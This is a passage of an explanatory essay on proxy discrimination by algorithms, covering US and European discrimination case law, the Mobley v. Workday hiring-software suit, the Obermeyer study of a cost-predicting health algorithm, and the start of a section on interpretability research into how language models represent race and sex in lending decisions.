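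The paper's subtitle, "proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", plays on two meanings of "intentional". In everyday use it means deliberate, but philosophers also use it to mean being about something, as a map is about a town. Johnson holds that proxies are intentional in the philosophers' sense. On this view, a proxy can be meaningfully about a protected class, even though nobody meant it to be, if discrimination against that class explains why the algorithm selects the people it does.

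This test could give a different result from refitting the model. Suppose that in world 2, where district affects default and group does not, members of A live in the north because landlords in the south refused to rent to them for decades. District would pass the refitting test, because its weight wouldn't change. But discrimination against A would be a large part of why the lender refuses 80% of A's applicants and 20% of B's. Whether that discrimination explains the selection in Johnson's sense is open to argument. A critic could say that the failing employer in the north explains each loan refusal, and that the landlords' discrimination explains only who lived there. To settle this, people would need the town's history as well as its repayment records, and they would have to agree on which parts of that history count as the explanation.

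Johnson also allows for a simpler case, in which the algorithm explicitly represents the protected class. Proxy discrimination then becomes ordinary discrimination with an extra step between the input and the decision. A neural network can work this way because, unlike the district card, it has room for a representation of group. If training on addresses, names and purchases has produced an internal feature for race, and the network's decisions depend on it, researchers who can read the network could find the feature and show what it does.

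## How the law judges a neutral rule

Courts were judging stand-ins for race and sex long before neural networks existed. In many of the leading cases, anyone could read the rule in a statute or company policy, and both sides agreed on how it worked. They disagreed about other facts, such as why the legislature or company had adopted the rule or how it affected the people it covered. Which facts mattered depended on the legal test, which varies by country and statute.

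### Judging a rule by the reason for it

In 1910, Oklahoma added a literacy test to its constitution. Voters had to be able to read and write any section of the document. The test exempted anyone who had the right to vote on or before January 1, 1866, or lived abroad at that time, along with their descendants. This exemption, known as a grandfather clause, did not mention race, but few states let Black men vote in 1866. The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny the vote because of race, came four years later. As a result, the test usually kept illiterate Black men from voting but not illiterate white men.

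The Supreme Court struck down the clause in Guinn v. United States (1915). Chief Justice White relied on the date rather than on anything Oklahoma's politicians had said. He could find no reason for choosing a time before the Fifteenth Amendment except to restore the conditions the amendment had ended. This is probably as close as a court can come to condemning a neutral rule just by reading it, but someone who knew no American history would have seen only an arbitrary date.

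Oklahoma's legislature soon adopted another stand-in for race. A 1916 law automatically registered people who had voted in 1914, when the grandfather clause still applied, and gave most others twelve days to register or permanently lose the vote. The Supreme Court did not strike down that law until 1939, in Lane v. Wilson.

The reason for a rule is often hard to tell from its text. In filling civil service jobs, Massachusetts ranked every military veteran who passed the exam above every non-veteran. Helen Feeney, who had never served, earned the second-highest mark on one exam in 1971 but was placed sixth on the list, behind five male veterans. According to *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025), 97.7% of veterans at the time were men.

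Massachusetts gave veterans preference for state jobs, which predictably kept women out of the best ones. In Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney (1979), the Supreme Court held that predicting an effect is different from seeking it. Feeney, who challenged the law, had to prove that the legislature had acted at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", the harm to women.

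She lost on the evidence about the law's purpose. The trial court had found that legislators wanted to reward veterans. Women who had served got the preference too, and the law also disadvantaged many men who had not served. Justice Marshall dissented. Until 1971 the law had exempted jobs "especially calling for women", which suggested to him that legislators had thought about women and had kept only the lower-grade jobs open to them. The justices all understood what the law did but disagreed about why the legislature had passed it.

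US courts apply much the same test to private employers. The Hazen Paper Company fired Walter Biggins when he was 62, a few weeks before he would have completed ten years of service and secured his pension. The evidence suggested that the company fired him to avoid paying the pension, which a separate statute forbids. In Hazen Paper v. Biggins (1993), the Supreme Court held that firing him for this reason would not by itself be age discrimination. Older workers tend to have served longer, but an employer can consider length of service while ignoring age, since a worker under 40 may have been at a firm longer than a newly hired 60-year-old.

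The Court added that the answer could change if an employer targeted workers close to a pension because it assumed they were old, using pension status as a proxy for age. The outcome therefore depended on the employer's aim. If age and length of service were unrelated, pension status would still be useful to a company that wanted to save on pensions, but not to one that wanted a younger workforce.

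To tell the exclusion lender from the repayment lender, a court can use the types of evidence the Supreme Court listed in Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation (1977). These include the events leading up to the decision, departures from the usual procedure, and what the decision-makers said at the time. The size of the effect also counts, but it is rarely enough on its own.

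Reading a rule does settle some cases. Johnson Controls, a battery maker, barred women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they could show that they were infertile. The company wanted to protect unborn children, but in 1991 the Supreme Court treated the policy as disparate treatment because it explicitly sorted workers by sex, and a good motive could not make it neutral. A lender whose card used group as an input would be in a similar position, and reading the card would be enough to show it.

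### Judging a rule by its effects

For years, Duke Power, an electricity company, had restricted Black workers at one North Carolina plant to the labor department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment, took effect on July 2, 1965. That day, the company began requiring new workers in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as have a high school diploma. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

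In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding that the company had not meant to discriminate with its diploma and test requirements. It still ruled against the company, because it read Title VII as covering the consequences of employment practices as well as their motives. The decisive evidence was that white employees who had no diploma and had joined before the requirements were doing the same jobs well, and that the company had never properly studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted performance.

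Griggs is the origin of disparate-impact law. Albemarle Paper v. Moody (1975) added a third step to its analysis, and Congress wrote all three into Title VII in 1991:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose with less of a disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

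Swisher thinks the first step suits machine learning badly, because a disparity may emerge from a hundred inputs together rather than from any single one. The statute helps somewhat by letting workers challenge a whole decision-making process if they can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

A mortgage lender that used the district card could face a similar three-step analysis under the Fair Housing Act. The refusal rates of 80% and 20% would satisfy the first step. The lender would answer that 18% of northerners default, compared with 12% of southerners. That is true in both worlds, so a court that asked only whether district predicts default would accept the card even in world 1, where district is a proxy for group.

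At the third step, a plaintiff might look for other data, such as records of missed rent. Suppose a lender using these records would refuse 300 members of A and 200 members of B (60% and 40%). If the records predicted default as well as district does, the plaintiff would have a good case. But in the strictest version of world 1, where nothing except group affects default, no records with these refusal rates could predict it as well. The 500 people refused would include only 80 future defaulters (60 from A and 20 from B), compared with 90 among the 500 refused under the card. A court that insisted on equal accuracy would have to accept district, even though district predicted default only by revealing group.

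What an employer must show also depends on the protected attribute. In age cases, it must show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and under Smith v. City of Jackson (2005) it need not show that no better alternative existed. A hiring model could therefore produce the same disparity for Black applicants and older applicants but be unlawful only toward Black applicants. In either case, a disparity alone does not violate the US Constitution. In Washington v. Davis (1976), the Supreme Court held that a police entrance test that Black applicants failed far more often than white applicants did not violate the Constitution without a discriminatory purpose.

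Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to deprioritize its enforcement. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints that rested on it, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for recipients of federal money. In January 2026, the housing department proposed to drop its rules too and leave the question to the courts, as Swisher notes, and the CFPB's change to the lending rules followed in July. The agencies could not repeal Title VII itself, so as of December 2026 workers can still bring disparate-impact claims on their own, but they have to find the data and pay for the statisticians, which a federal agency might once have done for them.

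### When the criterion itself is enough

In 1981, a Dutch youth training center turned down Elisabeth Dekker for a job, although its selection committee thought she was the best candidate. She was pregnant, and the center was worried about the cost of her leave, which its insurer would not cover. All the candidates were women, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 1990 that the refusal was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. Dekker did not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

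The US Supreme Court had considered a similar criterion in General Electric v. Gilbert (1976), a case over a company disability plan that excluded pregnancy. It held that the plan distinguished between pregnant women and everyone else, not between women and men. Congress overrode that decision two years later. The two courts understood the facts about pregnancy equally well but disagreed about what should count as treating someone differently because of sex.

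A British case went further, because the criterion had nothing to do with biology. Eastleigh Borough Council let people of state pension age swim free. The pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so when Mr. and Mrs. James, both 61, went swimming, she got in free and he paid 75 pence. Although the council wanted to help people on low incomes, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled by three votes to two in James v Eastleigh (1990) that the council had directly discriminated against Mr. James, because he would have swum free if he had been a woman. Someone reading the pool's price list would also have needed to know the national pension rules to notice the discrimination.

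Weerts and colleagues use such cases to build a test for algorithms. They distinguish two forms of direct discrimination. In the first, a decision rests on a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute, as in Dekker and James. In the second, the attribute influenced the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. Their test covers only the first form. A claimant must show both proxy capacity, here meaning an inextricable link between the criterion and the attribute, and proxy use, meaning that the criterion led the model to treat the claimant less favorably.

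Courts have not settled how closely the criterion must match the protected attribute. UK judges look for exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the protected attribute. James meets this standard because only men between 60 and 64 lost out, even though most men were unaffected. The European court has been less strict. In WABE (2021), it held that an employer who bans all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief does not directly discriminate, but that a ban on large, conspicuous signs might, because some religions require people to wear them. That ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge, so the correspondence was not exact.

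Weerts and colleagues infer that courts want something closer to a deterministic link than a statistical one. They illustrate this with the census dataset in which Datta and colleagues found that relationship status revealed gender. Overall, relationship status has only a moderate association with sex. But of 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one were men, and of 2,331 listed as "wife", all but three were women. The words are defined by sex, so the link is almost certainly inextricable. In the same data, all 23 people born in Laos fell into one racial category, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would find an inextricable link there, because the sample is tiny and there is no equally clear reason why someone of another race could not have been born in Laos.

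In Jyske Finans (2017), a Danish finance company asked a customer for extra identification because his driving license showed that he was born outside the EU. The European court held that a country of birth does not by itself establish anyone's ethnic origin. For a similar reason, the district card would probably not count as direct discrimination. The lender refuses 100 northern members of group B along with the 400 members of A, so living in the north is only statistically linked to group. A claim would therefore have to be for indirect discrimination, and the lender could try to justify the card.

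The second step also needs more than a causal chain. Weerts and colleagues imagine a woman who works at a women-only gym and is fired for stealing from a bag in the changing room. She would not have been there if she were not a woman, but her employer fired her because of the theft. Courts generally look for a criterion that had a significant influence on the decision, even if it was not the main cause.

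Someone with full access to a model could measure that influence by changing the criterion and observing how the output changes. This is harder when the proxy is a combination of inputs. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither attendance nor age alone predicts sex well, but every former pupil over a certain age is a man. It is unclear how complicated a combination courts would accept as a proxy, and a search through thousands of combinations will turn up some that match a protected group by chance. Weerts and colleagues therefore offer the test as a way to spot the clearest cases. A model that passes it could still discriminate directly in some other way.

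One such way is through the decision-maker's reasons, and a European court would have questions about the exclusion lender's. In a district where most residents were Roma, a Bulgarian electricity company, CHEZ, fixed its meters on poles six or seven metres up to prevent tampering, though elsewhere it put them at eye level. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained. In 2015, the European court left the final decision to a Bulgarian tribunal but explained what would point to direct discrimination. The company had said that Roma people were mainly responsible for the tampering, it had offered no proof that tampering was common in the district, and it had put every meter there out of reach, whoever the customer was. This evidence was about the company's assumptions, since everyone could already see where the meters were.

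### One criterion, two purposes

In July 2025, US Attorney General Pam Bondi sent federal agencies a memorandum that makes the legality of a neutral criterion depend on why it is used. It covers universities, state governments and other organizations that receive federal money. *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025) lists "cultural competence", "lived experience" and geographic targeting as examples of neutral criteria that can break the law. The test is whether an organization intends to help or hurt people because of a protected attribute. The CFPB adopted the same test for lenders a year later.

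Suppose two universities each reserve 50 scholarships for students from the north district, one because the north's schools rarely send anyone to college and the other because it wants more students from group A. Both use the same rule and choose the same students, but in the Attorney General's view only the second breaks the law. In her memorandum, she objects to recruiting in places chosen "primarily because of their racial or ethnic composition". She applies the same test to scholarships for first-generation students, meaning those whose parents did not go to college. She also advises organizations to document legitimate reasons for any criterion that might correlate with a protected attribute, and to check beforehand whether the criterion is a proxy. This advice is not binding, but she warns that organizations could lose their funding for unlawful practices.

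The memorandum applies only to organizations that intentionally use a criterion as a substitute for race or sex. It condemns criteria that organizations have "selected because they correlate with" protected characteristics, which might seem to cover world 1, where a training algorithm gives weight to district for more or less that reason. But a university that acted like the repayment lender would be safe, provided that it never looked into why its model worked.

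Lawyers dispute whether a purpose of this kind is enough to make a neutral criterion unlawful. Under Feeney, a neutral law is not sex discrimination unless the legislature meant to harm women. But Hellman points out that courts have not settled whether an intention to select by race always turns a neutral criterion into a proxy for race. She and Sonja Starr have argued that universities may use neutral criteria to increase racial diversity, while Brian Fitzpatrick has argued that they may not.

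The question came up in a case about Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia. In 2020, the school board dropped the entrance exam and reserved places for the best students at each middle school in the area, partly to make the school more diverse. The share of offers going to Asian American students fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023. It found no intention to harm Asian American students, whose share of offers was still higher than their share of applications. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024, with two justices dissenting. The board's wish for diversity was public, so the judges had to decide whether the law forbids that purpose.

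Hellman thinks that people who agree on all the facts still disagree about proxies because they use the word in two senses. In the descriptive sense, one trait is a proxy for another if the two are connected in some way, and she sees no way to choose whether that connection should be a statistical one, a shared history of injustice or an intention. In the normative sense, calling a trait a proxy for race means that the law or morality should treat using it like using race. She suspects that even Johnson's theory, which is meant to be descriptive, draws on moral intuitions about which cases seem wrong.

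Hellman argues that deciding what counts as a normative proxy requires answering two further questions. The first is whether discriminating "because of" race means having race as a reason for acting or only being caused to act by it. If it requires a reason, almost no machine learning system uses proxies, because systems have no reasons of their own and few people tell them to look for stand-ins for race. If a cause is enough, a system can use a proxy that nobody intended. The second question is why the law protects race and sex, since the answer determines which other traits deserve the same suspicion.

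Hellman answers that causes are enough, and that the law protects race and sex because decisions based on them are likely to demean people. On this view, a preference for first-generation students is not a proxy for race, even if a university adopts it to increase racial diversity, because it does not carry the insult that a racial preference might. A model that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, does use a proxy for sex, even if nobody intended it, because rejecting Wellesley graduates sends much the same message as rejecting women. Zip codes fall in between, because many people know about redlining, so a refusal by zip code has some of the meaning of a refusal by race.

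On this account, whether district is a proxy for group would depend on what people in the town take a refusal to lend in the north to mean, and the exclusion lender's motive would not settle it. The same card could therefore use a proxy in one town and not in another. Someone who thinks the law protects race because nobody should be sorted by it will see no reason to care about the message, and will probably side with the Attorney General. Hellman says she does not defend her answers in this paper, so it is more useful for locating the disagreement than for resolving it.

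### What Mobley v. Workday has decided

The best-known US case about hiring algorithms is still in progress. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to handle applications, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, accusing it of discriminating by race, age and disability.

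In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the main legal questions in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate. He argued that the company knew about the effects, but Feeney had established that knowledge is not enough. If he finds evidence of intent in Workday's files, he can ask to bring the claims back.

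In this ruling, Lin considered what the company intended and did not rule on whether software could intend anything, though Swisher explains the ruling by saying that an algorithm has no intent. The intent claims failed even though Lin accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that the tools could have worked out Mobley's race and age. His résumé showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college.

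At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that if the law applied only to employers, apparently nobody would be liable. She held that a vendor can count as an employer's agent, and so be liable, if the employer has handed over a traditional task such as rejecting candidates. A company that sells an ordinary spreadsheet would not be an agent, even if an employer used it to filter out everyone over 40. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) records that the EEOC had argued in April 2024 that Workday could be liable. Since October 2026,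 employers in Connecticut cannot use AI as a defense against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

Lin let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. Mobley had to allege a practice, a disparity and a causal link, and Lin thought that so many rejections, some of them in the middle of the night, made all three plausible. In May 2025, her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. That decision also rested on allegations, and the applicants had to clear only what Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar".

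Since then, the two sides have argued mostly about evidence. In May 2026, the court refused to give the plaintiffs the data from Workday's own bias tests, because the company's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. According to Swisher, the court said the plaintiffs might still be able to get the underlying records. In June, the judge refused to dismiss another set of claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*), including claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

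On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim, and to bar applicants from suing as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people, and that employers made the decisions. It says applicants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data Workday handed over did not include ages.

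Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. As of December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Full transparency would show how the software would score a given résumé and whether changing the graduation year would change the score. But the plaintiffs would still need to know how old the applicants were, which of them the software had scored, and what the employers did with the results.

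### Where each test gets its facts

The table assumes that a court has a complete description of the model and nothing else.

| Legal test | Fact it turns on | Would the description contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit use of a protected attribute (Johnson Controls) | Whether the rule sorts people by the attribute | Yes |
| Disparate treatment through a neutral criterion (Feeney, Hazen Paper) | Why the decision-maker chose the criterion | No, unless someone built the reason into the model |
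| Disparate impact: disparity | How outcomes differ between groups | No |
| Disparate impact: business necessity | Whether the criterion serves a real need of the job or business | No |
| Disparate impact: less discriminatory alternative | Whether something else would work as well with a smaller disparity | No |
| Direct discrimination in EU and UK law: inextricable link | Whether the criterion would apply to the person but for the attribute | Only the criterion, and not its link to the attribute |
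| Direct discrimination in EU and UK law: proxy use | Whether the criterion significantly influenced the outcome | Yes, if the model's output decides the outcome |
| Attorney General's memorandum of 2025 | Whether the organization chose the criterion in order to favor or disfavor a group | No, unless someone built the reason into the model |

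## When the variables are acceptable and the training target is not

The district card predicts default, which is what a lender wants to know. Other organizations want to know something they can't measure directly, such as how much care a patient needs, so they train a model to predict something they can measure. If the measured quantity understates the real one more often for one group than for another, a model can use only relevant variables, predict its target accurately and still treat that group badly.

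### Predicting cost in place of need

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used records from a large academic hospital to study one of the most widely used products. They compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015.

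The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications, past costs, age and sex, but not race. All of these inputs plausibly bear on how much care someone will need. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

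The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Adding race to the score would therefore have improved its cost predictions very little, and the refitting test that exposes the district card in world 1 would probably have detected no problem.

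A racial disparity appeared when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

The health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. It spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients, but more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work, child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases could all have kept Black patients from getting care. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up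 more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Whatever the causes, an accurate prediction of cost had to rank Black patients below White patients who were just as ill.

To estimate how this affected who got extra help, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is probably larger than any real algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was built to predict.

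Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models, again without race, that differed only in their target. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They tested the models on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the patients that each model scored in the top 3%.

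| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the quantity it was trained to predict, so accuracy can't determine which target to use. If a hospital switched from predicting total cost to predicting chronic conditions, the patients it reached would account for less of its spending but more of the illness, and nearly twice as many of them would be Black.

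The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then tried a target that combined health with cost, with the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

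On October 25, 2019, two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum makes the software, and told it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth answered that the model was "highly predictive of cost", Government Technology reported. That was true, but the regulators objected to using cost at all. They wrote that past spending favors white patients because they have had better access to care, according to the letter as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, because health systems were meant to combine the cost model with other information and, above all, doctors' expertise. The enrollment figures count against this defense, at least at the hospital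 in the study.

Privacy rules kept Obermeyer and colleagues from publishing the patients' records, so they released artificial records with similar statistics. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used this data to train two models with the same inputs and method. One learned to predict cost and the other to predict the number of chronic conditions, and the researchers converted both sets of predictions into numbers of conditions. The cost model underestimated the number of conditions by about 0.60 more for Black patients than for White patients. In the chronic-conditions model, this gap was 0.13. The cost model also overestimated the number by 0.73 more for women than for men, which a hospital that checked only for racial bias would have missed. The chronic-conditions model showed no such gap between women and men.

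Modenesi and colleagues caution that an audit against a recorded outcome can't detect bias in the outcome itself. A count of chronic conditions is also a recorded outcome, and patients generally need to see a doctor to be diagnosed. In the original study, Black patients averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for White patients. If some of the Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed, the count would understate their needs too, though presumably by less than cost does.

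Even a perfectly recorded target doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers experiments that vary the gender an application signals, and shows mathematically that a model trained on an unbiased outcome can still score the two versions differently. This is because the model gives some weight to signals of gender if they help predict that outcome.

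### Deciding what counts as a good employee

The hospital had a fairly clear idea of what it wanted to find, but employers often start with something vaguer, such as "good employees". In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) explain how data mining can discriminate without anyone intending it, and the choice of target is the first step at which this can happen. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), a joint statement to the EEOC, they say that data mining can only estimate what someone has already defined as good. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and different definitions may help or harm protected groups to different degrees.

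*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. Personability has no clear measure, so the employer may settle for predicting sales figures, which are easier to monitor.

Suppose a store has two applicants, Ana and Ben, and two accurate models. One predicts that Ana will sell $400,000 worth of goods in her first year and that Ben will sell $320,000. The other gives Ana a 30% chance of still working there after three years and Ben a 70% chance. The store should hire Ana if a good employee is someone who sells a lot in the first year, but Ben if it is someone who stays. A store that needs revenue now could defend using first-year sales as the target, while one that spends months training each new worker could defend using retention. More data would make the predictions more accurate but would not show which of them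 to act on.

The choice of target can also affect men and women differently. If women have tended to leave this store sooner because its shifts clash with school hours, a model that predicts who will stay will score women lower, while one that predicts first-year sales won't necessarily do so.

A training target can also give developers a reason to use proxies. Evolv built a tool to predict which workers would soon quit, and found that one of the best predictors was how far they lived from work. The company left distance out because it knew that residential segregation could make distance a proxy for race, but Barocas and Selbst report that other companies have used it. An employer that predicted sales instead might never have had to decide whether to use distance.

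Courts have some legal power to examine the choice of target. Barocas and Selbst argue that if a hiring model has a disparate impact under Title VII, a court should first ask whether the trait it predicts is related to the job, and only then how well the model predicts it. An employer that chose its target carelessly could lose on the first question even if its model is accurate. But many traits are related to a job, including both of the store's, and a court that accepts either one leaves the choice to the employer.

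Some targets also carry over past discrimination. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, recalls that St. George's Medical School had an admissions algorithm that learned to screen out women and racial minorities by training on the school's past decisions. She also cites a British welfare agency that wanted to detect fraud but used any inaccuracy in a claim as its target, which grouped honest mistakes with lies.

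Coston proposes a statistical test to catch such problems before anyone uses a model. An evaluator lists one or more outcomes that the model is allowed to predict and one that it is not, adjusts the model's scores to fit each outcome, and compares the errors. The model passes if the evidence shows that it predicts every permitted outcome better than the forbidden one. In her admissions example, the model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but not when it was race, though she treats a failure as inconclusive.

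The test's result depends on which variables the evaluator permits and which they forbid, and cost could go on either list. The health-care algorithm would probably have passed if the evaluator had accepted cost as a stand-in for need and forbidden race, but it would probably have failed if they had permitted illness and forbidden cost.

### The case for inspecting algorithms

A manager who rejects an applicant can make up a reason afterwards, and may not know the real one. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that this ambiguity often keeps courts from determining whether anyone discriminated, and that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. Whoever builds a model has to specify what it should predict, which inputs it can use and which examples it will learn from. With the right legal requirements, an investigator could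 inspect each of these choices. The justices in Feeney had to infer what a legislature had wanted, but the health-care algorithm's target could be identified directly because it was a column in a dataset.

Sendhil Mullainathan co-wrote both that article and the health-care study, which strongly supports the article's argument. Earlier researchers had mostly studied commercial algorithms from the outside and had to guess why they produced disparities. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores, the target and the patients' later health, so they could trace the disparity to the target, replace it and measure the difference. Nobody could retrain the hospital's doctors on a new target and count how many more Black patients they enrolled. This kind of analysis depends on access to data, which the plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday are still arguing over.

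Kleinberg and colleagues add that algorithms make trade-offs between competing values visible. With the three models above, a hospital can compare how much of its spending, how much illness, and how many Black patients each target would reach, whereas a committee of doctors could favor one goal over another for years without noticing.

A defender of transparency could go further and argue that inspection settled the case by itself. The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, and inspection showed that it predicted costs. Anyone could condemn it for failing to meet that goal, without appealing to an outside moral view. This is a good argument, and it may explain why the manufacturer was willing to work on a new target.

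But suppose the manufacturer had kept the algorithm and marketed it only as a way to find patients who would be expensive. The algorithm would then do exactly what the company said, and the same patients would still miss out on the extra nurses. Anyone who still objected would have to argue that hospitals shouldn't give out this kind of care by expected cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was reasonable in some respects, since the programs are partly meant to save money and the most expensive patients might benefit most. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. But the researchers also cite evidence that the programs don't lower costs overall and work mainly by preventing medical crises. That evidence weakens the case for predicting total cost. A hospital would still have to decide whether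 to aim at preventing crises or managing chronic illness. It might instead prefer to choose the patients whom the program would help most, which none of these three targets measures.

Inspection showed that the target was cost. Patients' health records were needed to show how far cost diverged from illness and whom the difference hurt. These findings barely depended on the model's weights, so a complete account of its internal workings would have added little. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) uses the same case to argue that an explanation of the model must be combined with an explanation of the racial inequalities in American health care.

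The judgment about the purpose of care was that two equally ill patients have an equal claim to a nurse's help, even if the health system has spent less on one of them. Without that premise, the $1,801 difference is only a fact about spending. Most people would probably accept the premise, but it doesn't determine how much weight a hospital may give to saving money. The manufacturer's revised target combined health with cost, so someone had to decide how much each should count.

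## What interpretability finds about protected attributes inside language models

The hospital's cost algorithm had a fixed list of inputs, and race was not among them. A large language model reads free text, so it can pick up an applicant's race from a name, a native language or a country of birth, even if nobody meant to supply it. Researchers who look for race or sex in the activations of such models usually find something, but three different claims are easy to confuse:

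- A model *represents* an attribute if its activations differ systematically between people who have the attribute and people who don't.
- The representation is *able to influence* a decision if changing it would change the output.
- The model *uses* the attribute if the attribute changes its decisions in ordinary cases, when nobody is tampering with its activations.

A loan officer might notice that an applicant's surname is Polish and be capable of holding it against her, but still treat her application like anyone else's. Noticing the surname resembles proxy capacity, and letting it affect the decision resembles proxy use. Being capable of holding it against her matters here because researchers can test for this in a network by changing its activations, which they can't do with a person. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of the work uses small open models from 2024 and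 2025 rather than the strongest systems on the market.

### Equal approvals, different activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined mortgage decisions by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer model from Google. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and ratio of loan to property value, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. The model had to answer A to approve or B to deny. "IT" stands for instruction-tuned, meaning Google trained the model further to follow instructions and to avoid, among other things, biased answers.

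The model approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It also approved more people with high credit scores, so its decisions evidently depended on the information in the applications. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, favoring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. With so few disagreements, a true gap in approval rates of more than about one percentage point is unlikely.

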